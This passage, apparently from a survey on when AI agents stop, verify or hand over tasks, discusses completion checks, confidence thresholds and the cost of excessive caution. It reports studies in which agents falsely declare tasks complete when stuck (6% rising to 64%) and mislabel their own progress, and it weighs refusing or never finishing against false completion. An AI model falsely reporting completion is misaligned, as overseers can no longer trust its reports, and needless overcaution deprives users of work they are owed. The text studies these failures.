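Compared with the controller, the certificate rule took 0.9 more decision turns per run and cost about a quarter of a cent more. The zero in its first column partly results from the rule's design, since the rule rejects exactly the unsupported answers that the study counts. The tasks were also artificial, and a program could check all of their requirements. As Liu notes, a certificate shows only that the record supports the answer. If the list leaves out a requirement or the record is false, the agent can still stop too early.

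Many tasks have some requirements that a program can check and others that need judgement. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematics in a form a computer can verify. For new work, the file must exist, compile, contain no general markers of unfinished work and include any proofs the task names. A language model judges whether the file meets the goal only after it passes these checks. The compiler should pass almost no invalid proofs, so retrying against it is fairly safe. The language model can wrongly accept a file, and a failed check sends the agent back to work, so the retry calculation applies to that last step.

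If an agent misreads the task and bases its check on the same misreading, the check cannot correct the mistake, even if it is otherwise flawless. For example, an agent might test the website because it misread a request about the mobile app.

### Handing over

Handing over the task avoids a false completion if the agent does it in time and the recipient can do the task or judge the result. The recipient can be a person or a more capable model. Park and colleagues mention sending a problem to such a model when the estimated chance of success is too low. In the CoinRun experiments, agents mostly asked for help only at the end wall, after passing the coin.

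The right moment to stop also depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a single confidence threshold for all of an agent's actions will be too strict for some and too lax for others. If deleting the wrong database is as bad as 100 hand-overs, the agent should act only if it is at least 99% confident of success, while a draft that a person will read anyway might need only 30%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark of legitimate tasks that an agent should halt, either before it starts or when something changes midway, and distinguishes tasks that only deliver information from those with irreversible effects.

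Agents may fail to hand over a task when they are stuck. Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed for an unfinished step and told the agent that another system would handle that step. The share of reports in which the agent wrongly called the task complete rose from 6% to 64%. Some of these reports may have referred only to the agent's own part, which would be reasonable, but a framework that ends the run on such a report would leave the task unfinished.

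### The cost of too much caution

An agent that never declares a task done has no false completions, but it is useless. If an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and a false completion is as bad as two hand-overs, declaring every task done gives an average loss of 0.2 hand-overs per task, while handing over every task gives a loss of 1. Pessimism about an unfamiliar but easy task can therefore make the loss five times as large.

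*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) treats failure to stop as a separate type of error, in which an agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer. This wastes money and can undo good work. If each extra round of changes has a 3% chance of breaking a correct patch, ten rounds have a 26% chance of breaking it.

Some recent models underestimate their progress once a task is complete. Wang and colleagues asked agents on telecom tasks to label their progress in each message to the customer, and compared the labels with the actual state of the system. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48% to 64% once it was complete. All their wrong labels on completed tasks described an earlier stage. A model may sensibly be waiting for the customer to confirm the repair, but a framework that relies on the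 label would keep the agent working.

A stopping signal can also fail because the agent omits it. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, one version of a system relied on progress markers from the model, and another ended the run when the model stopped calling tools. The version with markers had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower. A missing marker ended 22.7% of its runs, and the model ended another 1.6% by declaring completion too early. The two versions also had different instructions, so the missing markers may not explain the whole gap.

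A strict check without a second try has a similar drawback. In Iyengar's data, one coding agent solved 32.5% of its software issues on a single attempt. The share fell to 25.1% when the agent could submit only patches that a language model gave at least a 50% chance of being correct, because the check rejected some correct patches. These figures count a withheld patch as a failure. The check also stops some wrong patches, so it could still be worthwhile if a false completion does enough harm.

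A limit on tries keeps an agent from running forever when its work never passes a strict check. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* ends a run as failed if the model replies three times in a row without using a tool and the work still does not pass. The user can see from the "failed" status that the task needs attention, which would not be clear from an endless run or a false report of success. The best limit depends on how often later tries succeed, and a developer can measure that only on tasks like those the agent will meet.
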